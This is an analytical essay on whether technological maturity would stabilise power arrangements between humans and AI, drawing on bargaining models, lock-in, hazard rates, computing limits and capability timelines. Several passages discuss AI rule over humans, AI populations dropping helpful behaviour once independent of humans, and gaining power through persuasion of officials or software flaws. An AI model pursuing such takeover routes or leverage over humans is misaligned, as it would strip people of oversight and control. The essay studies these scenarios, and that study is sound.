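# Would technological maturity end the drift between human–AI arrangements?

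## The argument that the end of technical progress would settle relations between humans and AI

Technological maturity is a hypothetical state in which a civilization has nearly all the capabilities that physics allows. It interests writers on the long-term future because new technology has upset many political orders, and a civilization with nothing left to invent would be free of that disturbance. It also bears on whether humans, if they come to live alongside AI systems far more capable than themselves, would ever reach stable terms with them.

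An *arrangement* is a settled division of power, resources and rights between humans and AI systems. Humans might rule, deciding what AI systems are for and switching off any that disobey. The two sides might share power by treaty, with humans keeping the Earth, AI systems owning most industry in space, and each side able to punish the other for a breach. Or AI systems might govern humans. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarizes a dozen such futures from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. In "Benevolent Dictator", an AI runs society under strict rules and most people approve. In "Libertarian Utopia", humans and superintelligent machines coexist peacefully because of property rights.

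*Drift* is movement from one arrangement to another, whether by force, renegotiation or gradual change. For example, without anyone planning it, human rule might give way to a treaty once AI systems run the power grid, and the treaty might give way to AI rule once no human can check whether the AI systems are complying.

### What maturity means, and why anyone expects it

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), gives the standard definition of technological maturity as the attainment of capabilities that bring economic productivity and control over nature close to the maximum feasible "in the fullness of time", if no catastrophe gets in the way. A mature civilization could presumably settle space with self-replicating probes, redesign human biology, and run software copies of human brains.

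The definition concerns what a civilization can do, not what it owns. Bostrom estimates that a newly mature civilization would hold one planet and perhaps some nearby parts of its solar system, and would need billions of years to gather even 1% of the resources within its eventual reach. The capabilities relevant to judging an arrangement are those that affect power, such as weapons, surveillance and production. A capability reaches *saturation* when it levels off near its ceiling. Technological maturity is saturation in every capability.

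Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, offered a reason to expect technological maturity, which he called the technological completion conjecture. It holds that if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". The condition matters because a war or a worldwide ban could stop research well before maturity. Bostrom also named two ways the conjecture could fail even if research continued. Some capability might be consistent with physics but too hard to attain with any length of effort, or the only technology that provides it might be possible but never developed. He thought most neglected capabilities would arrive anyway, because general progress in instruments and understanding eventually makes them so easy to develop that a tiny effort is enough.

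A plateau is a halt in technical progress below the physical limit. A stable global regime might produce one by blocking new technology, but the longer the block has to hold, the more likely it is that something breaks it, whereas nobody can remove a physical limit. This makes maturity more attractive than a moratorium to someone hoping that drift will end.

### The stabilizing argument

In its simplest form the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

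1. While AI capability grows, the relative power of humans and AI shifts. (*Relative power* is what each party could secure for itself if agreement broke down, compared with the other.)
2. When relative power shifts, the stronger side has reason to demand new terms, and the old arrangement gives way.
3. Capability growth ends at technological maturity.
4. So renegotiation ends too, and the arrangement in force at that point stays.

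The most precise support for the first two premises comes from a bargaining model in Mohseni (2026), *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, in which humans and an AI population divide a fixed stock of resources. The AI population's *independence* is the fraction of its full output that it could produce without human help. If it cares nothing for human welfare and humans cannot hurt it, it will give humans no more than their help adds. Humans therefore get at most one minus its independence, which is 40% of the resources if independence is 60%, and 5% if independence is 95%.

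Capability cancels out of this calculation because it multiplies the AI's output with a deal and its output without one by the same factor. The terms of the deal depend instead on the AI's independence from humans, how much each side would lose in a conflict, and bargaining advantages such as speed and patience. Mohseni assumes that all of these shift in the AI's favour as capability grows, but the model does not prove it. He also allows that AI may continue to depend on humans if new tasks for humans keep appearing. Premise 1 is therefore plausible but unproved.

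Premise 2 is better supported. Mohseni proves that if the two sides reach a deal, the human share never rises as the AI becomes more independent, as conflict becomes more harmful to humans, or as the AI gains bargaining power. Even before power shifts, humans who foresee worse terms may halt AI development, although both sides would gain from continuing, because a party whose power is rising cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, considers such commitment problems especially likely between humans and AI.

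Premise 3 is the completion conjecture with its condition met. However, relative power can keep changing after invention stops. An AI population that knows how to run every mine and chip factory without people would still have to build the robots to do so, and its independence could keep growing long after the last discovery.

The bigger gap is between the premises and the conclusion. The premises show that one cause of renegotiation runs out. The conclusion that renegotiation ends also requires that nothing else changes an arrangement, which looks false. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models AI lineages, families of systems that share the same weights and infrastructure and so can all fail at once. If humans preferentially restore the systems that have helped them, helping humans works as insurance, and lineages that do some of it can outgrow lineages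 that do none. If the AI population then grows while the human capacity to restore it does not, each system can expect less rescue and the insurance loses value. Once AI systems can sustain their growth unaided, the helpful behaviour can disappear altogether, without any new invention. The model makes strong assumptions, and nobody has observed this happening, but it shows that drift without technical progress is a coherent possibility.

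### More careful versions

Authors who have thought carefully about long-run stability make a weaker claim than the simple argument does. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research organization Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill answers people who think that history's constant change will erase the effects of anything done today. He replies that past change does not imply future change. A roulette wheel is unpredictable while it spins, but the ball still ends up in one slot. Technological innovation has often disrupted existing power structures. That source of disruption would weaken as inventors used up the possible innovations, and it would disappear at maturity.

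But MacAskill lists maturity as one of several stabilizers. The others include AI-run institutions that enforce a constitution or treaty, rulers who do not die, a global concentration of power, and *defence dominance*, meaning that holding territory takes far fewer resources than seizing it. He says a lasting balance of power requires defence dominance both up to and at maturity. Castles and trenches each favoured defenders until attackers found ways to overcome them. If the final set of weapons favoured attackers, maturity would make their advantage permanent as well.

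Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, go further in spelling out what else would have to hold. Their subject is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Their main thesis is that AGI would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue chosen values for millions of years. Along the way they suggest that the world's values might stabilize by default, with no great effort from anyone, given four conditions together:

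- technological maturity, so that new technologies stop shaking things up;
- human immortality, which reduces the drift that comes with new generations;
- the ability to align AGI systems with any goal, cheaply and stably;
- AGI systems that are equally good at intermediate aims, such as gathering resources, whatever their final goals, so that few values outcompete others.

They call the combination "not very unlikely" and suggest that it may be true. Technological maturity is only one of the four conditions, and a human population that still aged and died would go on changing its mind even with perfect technology. Under the third condition, people can easily give an AI any goal they like, so AI systems need not be a party with interests of their own, and the people who set the goals would have to bargain with each other instead. The four conditions are also meant to stabilize values, but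 two parties with fixed values can still come into conflict over who gets what.

Technology may stop overturning the political order even before technical progress ends. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that once one coalition is dominant and can produce any number of loyal AI systems, no invention is likely to enable a powerless faction to overtake it.

Bostrom, who defined technological maturity, did not think it guaranteed stability. His 2013 paper describes a catastrophe called "ephemeral realization", in which a civilization reaches maturity and uses it well, but then decays because flaws present at the start split it into competing factions. He thought treaty or conquest would probably end any war between them, but he was less reassuring about economic competition among machine intelligences. He also expected a mature civilization to have fewer dangerous technologies left to discover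 and superintelligent advice on handling the ones it had. Similarly, the analyst Holden Karnofsky wrote in *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021) that technology could remove ageing, generational turnover, administrative chaos and natural disasters as sources of change, but that military competition between societies might remain.

### Lock-in

Discussions of permanence usually use the term *lock-in*. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say that a feature of the future is locked in at a given time if, before that time, there was notable uncertainty about how it would turn out in the long run and, afterwards, far fewer outcomes have more than a trivial probability. This is different from the end of drift. Human extinction would meet the definition, and so would independent space colonies spreading so far apart that nobody could ever coordinate them again.

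They chose this wording over that of the philosopher Toby Ord, who defines lock-in as key aspects of a civilization becoming almost impossible to change. Ord's definition requires deciding who counts as able to make the change, which is awkward when the beings in charge could alter things but have been built never to want to. Their own wording, they admit, does not distinguish a society frozen by a rash decision from a thoughtful one that stays open to argument but is unlikely to be persuaded.

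On this definition, lock-in and drift can coexist. MacAskill gives the example of whether the United States or China becomes the global hegemon after the creation of superintelligence. The winner's form of government might later change beyond recognition, but the outcome of the race would still have shaped everything after it. Similarly, a war that destroyed all human leverage would be a lock-in event even if AI systems kept changing how they treated people for the next million years. Whether a particular treaty will last is a narrower question that this definition isn't suited to answering.

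### Arrangements as states with yearly chances of change

One such tool is a model in which each arrangement is a state with a certain chance each year of changing into each of the others. The sum of these chances is the arrangement's *hazard rate*, the chance per year that it ends, given that it has lasted so far. If the hazard rate is a constant *h*, the chance of lasting *t* years is (1 − *h*)^*t*, which for small *h* is very close to e^(−*ht*).

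| Hazard rate per year | Average duration | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting 1,000,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 years | 37% | 0.004% | practically zero |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 90% | 37% | practically zero |
| 1 in a million | 1,000,000 years | 99.99% | 99.9% | 37% |

An arrangement with a 0.1% risk of ending each year is more likely than not to end within a thousand years, though most people would ignore a risk that small in their own affairs.

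Technological maturity removes some of the risks that could end an arrangement between humans and AI, but leaves others unchanged. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an arrangement faces a yearly risk of 1% from new technology, 0.06% from quarrels over terms, and 0.04% from changing values. Its hazard rate is then 1.1% a year, and it lasts about 91 years on average. Maturity removes the first risk and raises the average to 1,000 years, but the chance of lasting 10,000 years is still only about 1 in 22,000. Drift ends only if every risk becomes negligible, and what counts as negligible depends on how long the arrangement has to last.

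Hazard rates can change over time. MacAskill describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which leaders who can hold power for ten years use that time to secure the next twenty, then the next forty. How well this works depends on how fast the risk falls. If every stage carries a 5% risk of failure, the regime has a 60% chance of surviving ten stages (a little over 10,000 years) and a 36% chance of surviving twenty (about 10 million years), but it still fails eventually. If the risk starts at 5% and halves each time the stage length doubles, the regime has about a 90% chance of never failing. An arrangement can last forever only if the risks it still faces add up to a finite total.

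The same arithmetic supports an argument for stability that does not depend on technological maturity. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that if some arrangements are never left once entered, and there is a fixed chance of entering one each year, a society should be expected to end up in one given enough time. At 0.1% a year, the chance of having entered one is 63% within 1,000 years and over 99.99% within 10,000. Karnofsky argues informally that societies that oppose lock-in keep getting new chances to turn in favour of it, while a few years in favour could be enough to make it permanent.

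The argument's weak spot is its assumption that the yearly chance of entering a stable state is fixed. If that chance shrinks fast enough, a society can drift indefinitely. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman fairly reply that a world where stable states have become permanently very unlikely has already stabilized in at least one respect. It is less clear that any arrangement is impossible to leave, but one that is very hard to leave has much the same effect. If a society leaves arrangement A for B at 1% a year and returns at one in a million, it never stops moving between them, but in the long run it spends 99.99% of its time in B. The arrangement that is hardest to leave could as easily be AI rule as a treaty that is fair to humans.

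A civilization could also keep changing after it has run out of new states to enter. Bostrom notes in the 2009 essay that a closed system with finitely many possible states must either settle into one of them or return to states it has already been in. A mature civilization could cycle from human rule to treaty to AI rule and back to human rule while its technology stayed the same.

Anyone judging whether a given arrangement would last therefore has to find out which ways of leaving it stay open after maturity, and whether it can survive until then. That comes down to ten questions:

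1. Which of the capabilities that matter for power have a physical ceiling, and how far away is it?
2. When might capability growth stop?
3. Which causes of conflict remain once relative power is fixed?
4. Does the gap between humans and AI freeze at the ceiling, or does it widen or close?
5. Does the settlement of space keep changing the balance of power after invention has ended?
6. How would the parties divide a stock of resources that no longer grows?
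7. Do the parties keep the values they had when they agreed?
8. If they do, does competition still replace one set of values with another?
9. How long did political orders last in past societies that had little technical change?
10. What must the parties secure before capability stops growing, while each can still hold the other to a bargain?

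## Which abilities have a physical ceiling, and how far away it is

A capability can saturate only if something bounds it. Testing for a bound means stating the capability as a quantity, looking for a law of physics or a theorem that caps it, and asking whether anyone could get near the cap. Collecting sunlight is an easy case, since no panel can deliver more energy than falls on it. Being good at war can't be stated as a single quantity, because it combines factories, weapons, spying and strategy, some of which have ceilings while others may not.

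The laws of physics set an upper bound on a capability. Evidence for a lower bound comes from things that already exist, such as the human brain, and from what the engineer Eric Drexler calls theoretical applied science, which uses simulation and derivation from established laws to study machines that nobody can build yet. Bostrom considers it arguably the best method for judging what future technology could do, though he warns that it won't always give a definite yes or no. The real ceiling for a mature civilization lies somewhere between the two bounds, which are very far apart even for computing, where the laws are clear.

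### The limits on computing

Computers turn electricity into heat, and some of that heat is unavoidable. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit at temperature *T* releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin). At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this minimum is 2.87 × 10^−21 joules, so one joule allows at most 3.48 × 10^20 erasures. Erasure releases heat because it turns two possible states, 0 and 1, into one. The laws of motion never merge two states, so the lost distinction must pass into the random motion of nearby molecules, which is heat.

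Only logical operations that lose information have to dissipate a minimum amount of energy. The physicist Seth Lloyd recounts in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000) that John von Neumann guessed in the 1950s that every logical operation must dissipate *kT* ln 2. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that any computation can run entirely on reversible steps, which lose no information. A real machine would still make errors, and clearing an error requires an erasure, which dissipates energy. Halving the machine's temperature halves the minimum energy for each erasure, but a surface at half the temperature radiates only a sixteenth as much heat, so it has to be sixteen times larger to radiate the same amount.

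Energy limits speed as well. A system with average energy *E* needs at least πħ/2*E* seconds to pass from one state to a fully distinct one, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant (1.05 × 10^−34 joule-seconds). It can therefore perform at most 2*E*/πħ operations per second, however its designer divides the work among its parts. Lloyd applied this to an "ultimate laptop", one kilogram of matter in a volume of one litre with all its mass available as energy, and got 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. Even with an error rate of one in ten billion operations, the laptop would have to take in and give off 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun's output. For matter that remains in the form of atoms, Lloyd estimates about 10^40 operations per second per kilogram. The upper bound may also be too high. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues for limits about a thousand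 times lower if the machine works in parallel, and about a billion times lower if it works one step at a time.

The Bekenstein bound limits memory. A sphere of radius *R* containing energy *E* can hold at most 2π*RE*/(*ħc* ln 2) bits, where *ħ* is the reduced Planck constant and *c* is the speed of light. For a kilogram of matter in a one-litre sphere, the limit is about 1.6 × 10^42 bits. Lloyd's thermodynamic estimate for the same kilogram is far lower, about 2 × 10^31 bits, and storing one bit per atomic nucleus would give about 10^25. Since these figures are all finite, a given region of space can hold only a limited number of different designs.

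The speed of light limits how large a machine can be and still act as a single unit. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) point out in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* that light travels only 16 centimetres during one clock cycle of an H100, an AI chip that Nvidia released in 2022. A signal takes at least 67 milliseconds to get halfway round the Earth, during which the same chip completes about 120 million cycles. A civilization can keep adding computers, but distant ones will always have out-of-date information about each other.

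### What the Sun could pay for

The Sun puts out 3.8 × 10^26 watts. If a civilization captured all of it and spent it on erasing bits at room temperature, the most it could do is

3.8 × 10^26 joules per second × 3.48 × 10^20 erasures per joule ≈ 1.3 × 10^47 erasures per second.

Both inputs come from *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026), which estimates how much computing civilizations of different sizes could run. To shed their heat at that temperature, the computers would need a radiating shell with a radius about 1.7 times the Earth's distance from the Sun.

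For comparison, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You, 2026) puts the world's AI computing at the equivalent of around 20 million H100s. Ho and colleagues give the chip's peak as 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles the speed, so the whole stock can perform about 4 × 10^22 eight-bit operations per second. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Forethought, 2025) assumes that each operation has to erase about ten bits. On that assumption, today's AI computing needs at least 4 × 10^23 erasures per second, and the Sun could power about 3 × 10^23 times as many.

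The estimate of today's computing is crude, since it leaves out phones and ordinary servers and assumes every chip runs at its advertised peak. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the stock of computing tripled in 2025, but a tripling narrows the gap to the physical ceiling by only half an order of magnitude. Sharma, who starts from electricity use instead of chip sales, gets between 2 × 10^21 and 11 × 10^21 operations per second for 2024, which fits the estimate reasonably well given the growth since.

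About 16 of the missing orders of magnitude come from energy, and the other seven or so from efficiency. AI data centres had a power capacity of tens of gigawatts by late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, and the Sun's output is roughly ten thousand trillion times that. Closing the efficiency gap would take much invention, but most of the energy gap could be closed by construction, which could go on long after the last discovery about chips.

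### How much room chips have left

Estimates for chips alone range from two orders of magnitude to twenty, mostly because their authors measure different things.

Ho and colleagues estimated how energy-efficient the present kind of chip, known as CMOS, could become. They added up the energy needed to switch transistors, charge the wires between them and make up for leaking current. Storing a bit reliably takes perhaps ten to a hundred times Landauer's minimum, and they assumed that one 4-bit operation switches between 30 and 3,000 transistors. Their central estimate is 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule, about 200 times better than chips of 2023. The uncertainty is wide, with a range of 3 × 10^14 to 10^18 operations per joule for transistor switching alone. They left out reversible designs, which would need a different kind of hardware.

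Forethought compares the best current chips, which perform about 10^13 operations per joule, with Landauer's limit, assuming ten erasures per operation, and finds room for efficiency to improve by about 6.5 orders of magnitude. The solar calculation implies slightly more room because it divides by the total power that data centres draw, including cooling. For a single logic gate, *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (2026) puts waste heat at typically 10^5 times the minimum, and *Photons = Tokens* (2026) puts it at between 10^3 and 10^6 times.

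| Comparison | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chips of 2023 with the best possible CMOS chips | about 200 times | Ho and colleagues |
| One switch of a logic gate with Landauer's minimum | 10^3 to 10^6 times | *Photons = Tokens* |
| One 8-bit operation with ten erasures at Landauer's minimum | about 3 × 10^6 times | Forethought |
| AI hardware producing one token (a word or part of one) with the thermodynamic limit | 10^19 to 10^20 times | *Photons = Tokens* |

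Human brains offer some evidence that silicon can become much more energy-efficient. Sharma estimates that a brain, which runs on about 20 watts, does roughly 30 to 3,000 times as much computation per joule as AI hardware in sustained use. This range is uncertain because neuroscientists' estimates of how many operations the brain performs differ by a factor of a hundred.

The last row of the table is so much larger than the others because a language model performs roughly 10^12 operations to produce one token. That number depends on the algorithm, not on a law of physics, and a better algorithm might need far fewer operations.

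### Computing and design knowledge

*Design knowledge* means knowing what to do with energy, matter and computing: which algorithm to run, which machine to build, which strategy to follow, which argument will persuade a listener. Unlike raw computing, which has the ceilings described above, design knowledge mostly has no simple physical ceiling, and it can matter far more than computing does.

Code-breaking shows how much a better algorithm can reduce the work a task requires. A cipher with a 256-bit key has about 10^77 possible keys. Even if testing each key took only the minimum energy needed to erase one bit, trying them all would take the Sun's entire output for some 3 × 10^22 years. But in 1996 the computer scientist Lov Grover found an algorithm that lets a quantum computer search the same keys in about 2^128 steps. At the same unrealistically low energy per step, the search would need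 about 270 terawatt-hours, less than the world's data centres used in 2024. No existing quantum computer can run such a search, and a real one would use vastly more energy per step. Still, Grover's algorithm cuts the number of steps by 38 orders of magnitude, which is more than the gap between today's AI computing and what the Sun could power.

Forethought estimates that AI software has about 12 orders of magnitude of room for improvement. A person's lifetime learning takes roughly 10^24 operations. Forethought assumed that training GPT-6, which OpenAI had not yet built, would take 10^29, or five orders of magnitude more. It then added four to ten orders because children spend little time in focused study and because evolution is unlikely to have found the best learning algorithm. Forethought rightly calls its note rough, since the added orders are a guess at how far the brain is from the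 best possible learner, and no law of physics determines that distance.

Counts of computing operations can also understate how fast capability grows. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

Some limits on ability come from mathematics rather than physics. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which show that no method can compute a quantity called the permanent of a matrix using only polynomially many additions and multiplications. The proofs concern exact answers, though, and someone trying to gain power can often make do with approximate ones. A long search without success does not prove that such a limit exists. In the same month, OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, the standard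 method for allocating limited resources, after researchers had looked for one for decades.

Strategy has a ceiling in games with fixed rules. Chess has finitely many positions, so perfect play exists and can't be improved on. War and politics have no fixed rules, and the best plan for each side depends on what the other is doing. Persuasion has a ceiling because a listener can't become more than certain, but nobody knows how close to certainty the best possible persuader could bring an ordinary person, or on which subjects. An arrangement that depends on human voters or officials keeping their own judgement is more vulnerable if such a persuader could bring them close to certainty on the subjects they decide.

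### Whether useful discoveries can run out

There are about 10^130 possible proteins that are 100 amino acids long. Over its remaining five billion years or so, the Sun could power about 2 × 10^64 bit erasures at room temperature. A civilization that used one erasure per design could check every design with a description of up to 213 bits, which is about 27 letters of plain text. Reversible computing would allow more checks, but they would still cover only a negligible fraction of the possible designs for aircraft or legal systems. So the objection to technological maturity is that no one could check every possible design, and a better one could always turn up.

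Part of the answer is that designs greatly outnumber capabilities. Bostrom's completion conjecture covers only "important basic capabilities", and a civilization can be able to reach other stars without having considered every possible starship. A bolder reply is that stability requires an end only to discoveries that change relative power. Inventors could go on improving music, medicine and pure mathematics forever without disturbing any treaty.

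This reply works well where physics caps the thing being improved. If solar collectors already capture 90% of the light that falls on them, no later invention can raise their output by more than about 11%. Similarly, if chips already run close to Landauer's limit, a rival designer could make them only slightly more efficient without switching to reversible computing. An AI population's independence from human help is also capped, at 100%. Once the AIs need no human help, new ways of replacing human workers can't weaken the human side any further.

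Physical ceilings don't settle relative power in contests where a small advantage decides everything. One clever idea might be enough to find a flaw in the software that controls a fleet of spacecraft, and whoever found it would gain the fleet. Someone might also find a shortcut through a cipher or a new way of manipulating officials. Such discoveries would change relative power even if factories, chips and engines had reached their ceilings a million years earlier. Some of these openings can be closed for good. The one-time pad, for example, is a cipher that is provably unbreakable when its users follow the rules. But most security has no such proof, and people can't be checked against a design specification because they weren't built to one.

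How much this matters depends on how quickly such discoveries become rarer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten years after everything else has saturated there is still a 1% chance per year of a discovery that upsets the balance. If that chance falls in inverse proportion to the time elapsed, reaching 0.5% in year 20, there is an even chance of at least one such discovery by year 10,000, and one is practically certain over a long enough period. If it falls in inverse proportion to the square of the time elapsed, there is a 90% chance that none ever comes. Nobody knows which pattern is more accurate. With this reply, the argument therefore holds for industrial and computing power, but for security and persuasion the reply is circular.

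### Telling a pause from a ceiling

A temporary slowdown can look the same at first as a permanent one. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the computing capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. It also found hints of a further slowdown, but they were not statistically significant and might reflect "a lull between generations" of chips. Nvidia had only just started shipping the next generation.

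Several signs suggest that a plateau is only a pause:

- Performance has stopped far short of every known limit. If chips stalled at today's efficiency, they would be about six orders of magnitude short of Landauer's. This is suggestive rather than decisive, since, as Lloyd says of his own limits, nothing guarantees that anyone will ever reach them.
- Something that already exists does better, as the brain probably does on energy.
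- Effort has fallen. If governments ban a line of research or investors leave it, results will flatten wherever the ceiling is. Flat results in spite of growing effort are better evidence of a ceiling.
- Only one route has run out. AI developers have cut their number formats from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go further. But chips still gain from better architecture and denser transistors.
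- Nobody can explain why progress stopped. Linear programming had no theorem standing in the way of a strongly polynomial algorithm, only a long record of failure.

For software security or persuasion, the only evidence about future discoveries may be how long it has been since the last one, and that evidence is weak. Laplace's rule of succession, which starts by treating every possible yearly chance of a discovery as equally likely, puts the chance of one next year at 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* years without any. After a century without a discovery, the chance of one in the next year is about 1%, but the chance of at least one in the next century is about a half. The chance of at least one in the next thousand years is also about a half after a thousand years without any.

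## When capability growth might stop

Where someone has estimated a ceiling, the time until growth stops can be estimated by dividing the gap between today's level and the ceiling, in orders of magnitude (factors of ten), by the number of orders gained each year. A gap of ten orders closes in 10 years at one order a year, and in 100 years at a tenth of an order a year. This method is better than counting the years since the last discovery, which is a poor guide to when growth will stop.

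Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025) estimates that AI software could become 6 to 16 orders of magnitude more efficient before reaching effective limits. How long that would take depends on how fast efficiency improves. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data had cut the computing needed for a given score 12-fold and better model designs 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, efficiency grew about 44-fold in six years, or 0.27 orders of magnitude a year. At that rate, software would reach Forethought's limits in about 22 to 58 years. The leading companies may well be improving faster, since Patel and Han covered only published methods and only the first stage of training. METR, an organization that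 evaluates AI models, tracks the length of the tasks they can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth in that length at about tenfold, or one order of magnitude, a year, but this rate can't be applied to Forethought's estimate because it measures task length rather than efficiency.

### How research costs and feedback change the date

Simple division works only if progress keeps its speed right up to the ceiling. If progress runs at one order of magnitude a year until three orders remain, and then slows in proportion to what is left, it comes within a factor of two of the ceiling after 14 years and within 1% after about 27. At a tenth of the speed, the figures are 140 and 270 years. Progress of this kind never reaches the ceiling, so any date for saturation depends on how close counts as close enough. A factor of two may be close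 enough for chip efficiency, but not for a contest that a 1% advantage would decide.

Research also tends to require more effort over time. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that keeping chip density doubling on schedule took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They estimated that research productivity in the American economy as a whole halves about every 13 years. In the growth model that Jones proposed in 1995, technology can keep growing at a steady rate only if the number of researchers keeps growing too. With a fixed number of researchers, technology improves ever more slowly but never stops improving, because the model sets no upper limit on it.

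If each tenfold improvement takes twice as much research as the one before, and the first takes a year, a fixed research staff needs 1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 512 = 1,023 years for ten of them. The last one takes about half of that time. If research effort grows by 10% a year, the same ten improvements take about 49 years.

AI complicates this, because better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, whether progress speeds up depends on how much algorithms improve when the research effort behind them doubles. Each gain makes the next one come sooner if their quality at least doubles; otherwise progress slows down. Estimates from past research allow for either outcome, with a good chance that progress would speed up.

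If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, each doubling of quality takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before, where *r* is the number of doublings in quality per doubling of research effort. The table shows the result for a gap of ten orders of magnitude, alongside the earlier cases. Every case except the second starts at a pace of one order of magnitude a year.

| Assumption about research | Time to gain ten orders |
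|---|---|
| Steady progress, one order a year | 10 years |
| Steady progress, a tenth of an order a year | 100 years |
| Each order takes twice the research of the last, fixed staff | 1,023 years |
| The same, with research effort growing 10% a year | about 49 years |
| AI does the research, *r* = 1.2 | 2.7 years |
| AI does the research, *r* = 0.8 | about 500 years |

Nobody knows *r* well enough to choose between the last two rows, and they differ by five centuries.

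### Published estimates

Forethought counts its 6 to 16 orders of magnitude from the moment when AI can do AI research without human help. Effective computing for AI training, which combines the amount of computing with how efficiently it is used, had been growing about tenfold a year, so Forethought translates the gap into 6 to 16 years' worth of progress at that rate. The calendar time could differ, because automated researchers might make that progress much faster, and because part of the tenfold growth came from buying more chips, which doesn't improve software. To deal with the uncertainty, the paper repeatedly draws its inputs at random from wide ranges and looks at the spread of results.

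The distance to the limits is the input I would trust least, if only because of where it came from.

The author explains in a comment on the paper that the method was to ask people how far efficiency could improve beyond the level of the brain, then have others review the guesses. The author calls the results "especially speculative" and accepts that a much wider range would be fair. Erdil and Barnett, whom *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* cites as sceptics, doubt that the process would last for more than one order of magnitude. Even if they are right, a stall would show only that the feedback had ended, and slower progress could continue for a long time.

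Physical industry would probably lag behind. *The industrial explosion* (2025), also from Forethought, estimates that AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, while robot technology takes perhaps one to four years. Robots also need longer to build more robots than AI needs to produce better AI. It forecasts that AI-directed human workers would raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robot factories would then take over, doubling in number about once a year with current physical technology. Very small machines that build things to order might follow.

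AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* reaches the same yearly doubling using the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. The tables can be used to estimate how quickly an economy could reproduce its own equipment if machines supplied all the labour. According to Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, the result holds even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation. All of these sources estimate how fast industry would grow, but none gives a date at which it would stop growing.

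### How long growth can compound

We can put a limit on growth without estimating any technological ceiling. The economist Robin Hanson pointed out in *This Is the Dream Time* (2009) that if income doubled only once a century, it would grow by a factor of 10^3000 in a million years, while our descendants would by then have only the galaxy's 10^70 or so atoms to work with. On this argument, innovation that keeps multiplying output must largely end within a cosmically short time.

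*This Can't Go On* (Karnofsky, 2021) calculates that an economy growing at the present rate of about 2% a year would be 1.02^8200, or about 3 × 10^70, times its current size after 8,200 years. There are probably fewer than 10^70 atoms in the galaxy, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's. The same growth would take about 16,000 years at 1% a year and 1.6 million years at 0.01%. An economy that doubled every year would reach that size in 234 years.

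Economic growth could continue for a while after material output levelled off, because people might pay more and more for better music or company, which need not use more matter. But continued growth would eventually require each atom, on average, to yield more value than everything humanity now produces, which is hard to believe even for goods like these.

So the calculation rules out growth at anything like the present rate for another ten thousand years, but not slower kinds of improvement. An economy that added an amount equal to today's output every 35 years would be only about 235 times as large after 8,200 years, and it could keep growing for far longer. The argument also doesn't cover inventions that change relative power without raising output, such as a new way to break a cipher. And war or a shortage of materials could end growth while most technology was still undiscovered. The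 8,200 years are a limit on how long the present growth rate can last, and a civilization might reach maturity long before or long after that.

### The pace of AI at the end of 2026

Forethought's estimate starts when AI can automate AI research, which may happen soon. METR had unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and saw no strong diminishing returns. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

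The assessment led several forecasters to bring their dates forward. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The speed of recent progress surprised them. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of an AI-driven acceleration this large by November at under 4%.

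If full automation comes in 2027 and software then improves by one order of magnitude a year, Forethought's 6 to 16 orders of magnitude of possible software improvement would run out between 2033 and 2043. If *r* is 1.2, they would run out around 2030. If *r* is 0.8 and no chips are added, six orders of magnitude would take about 50 years and sixteen about 16,000 years.

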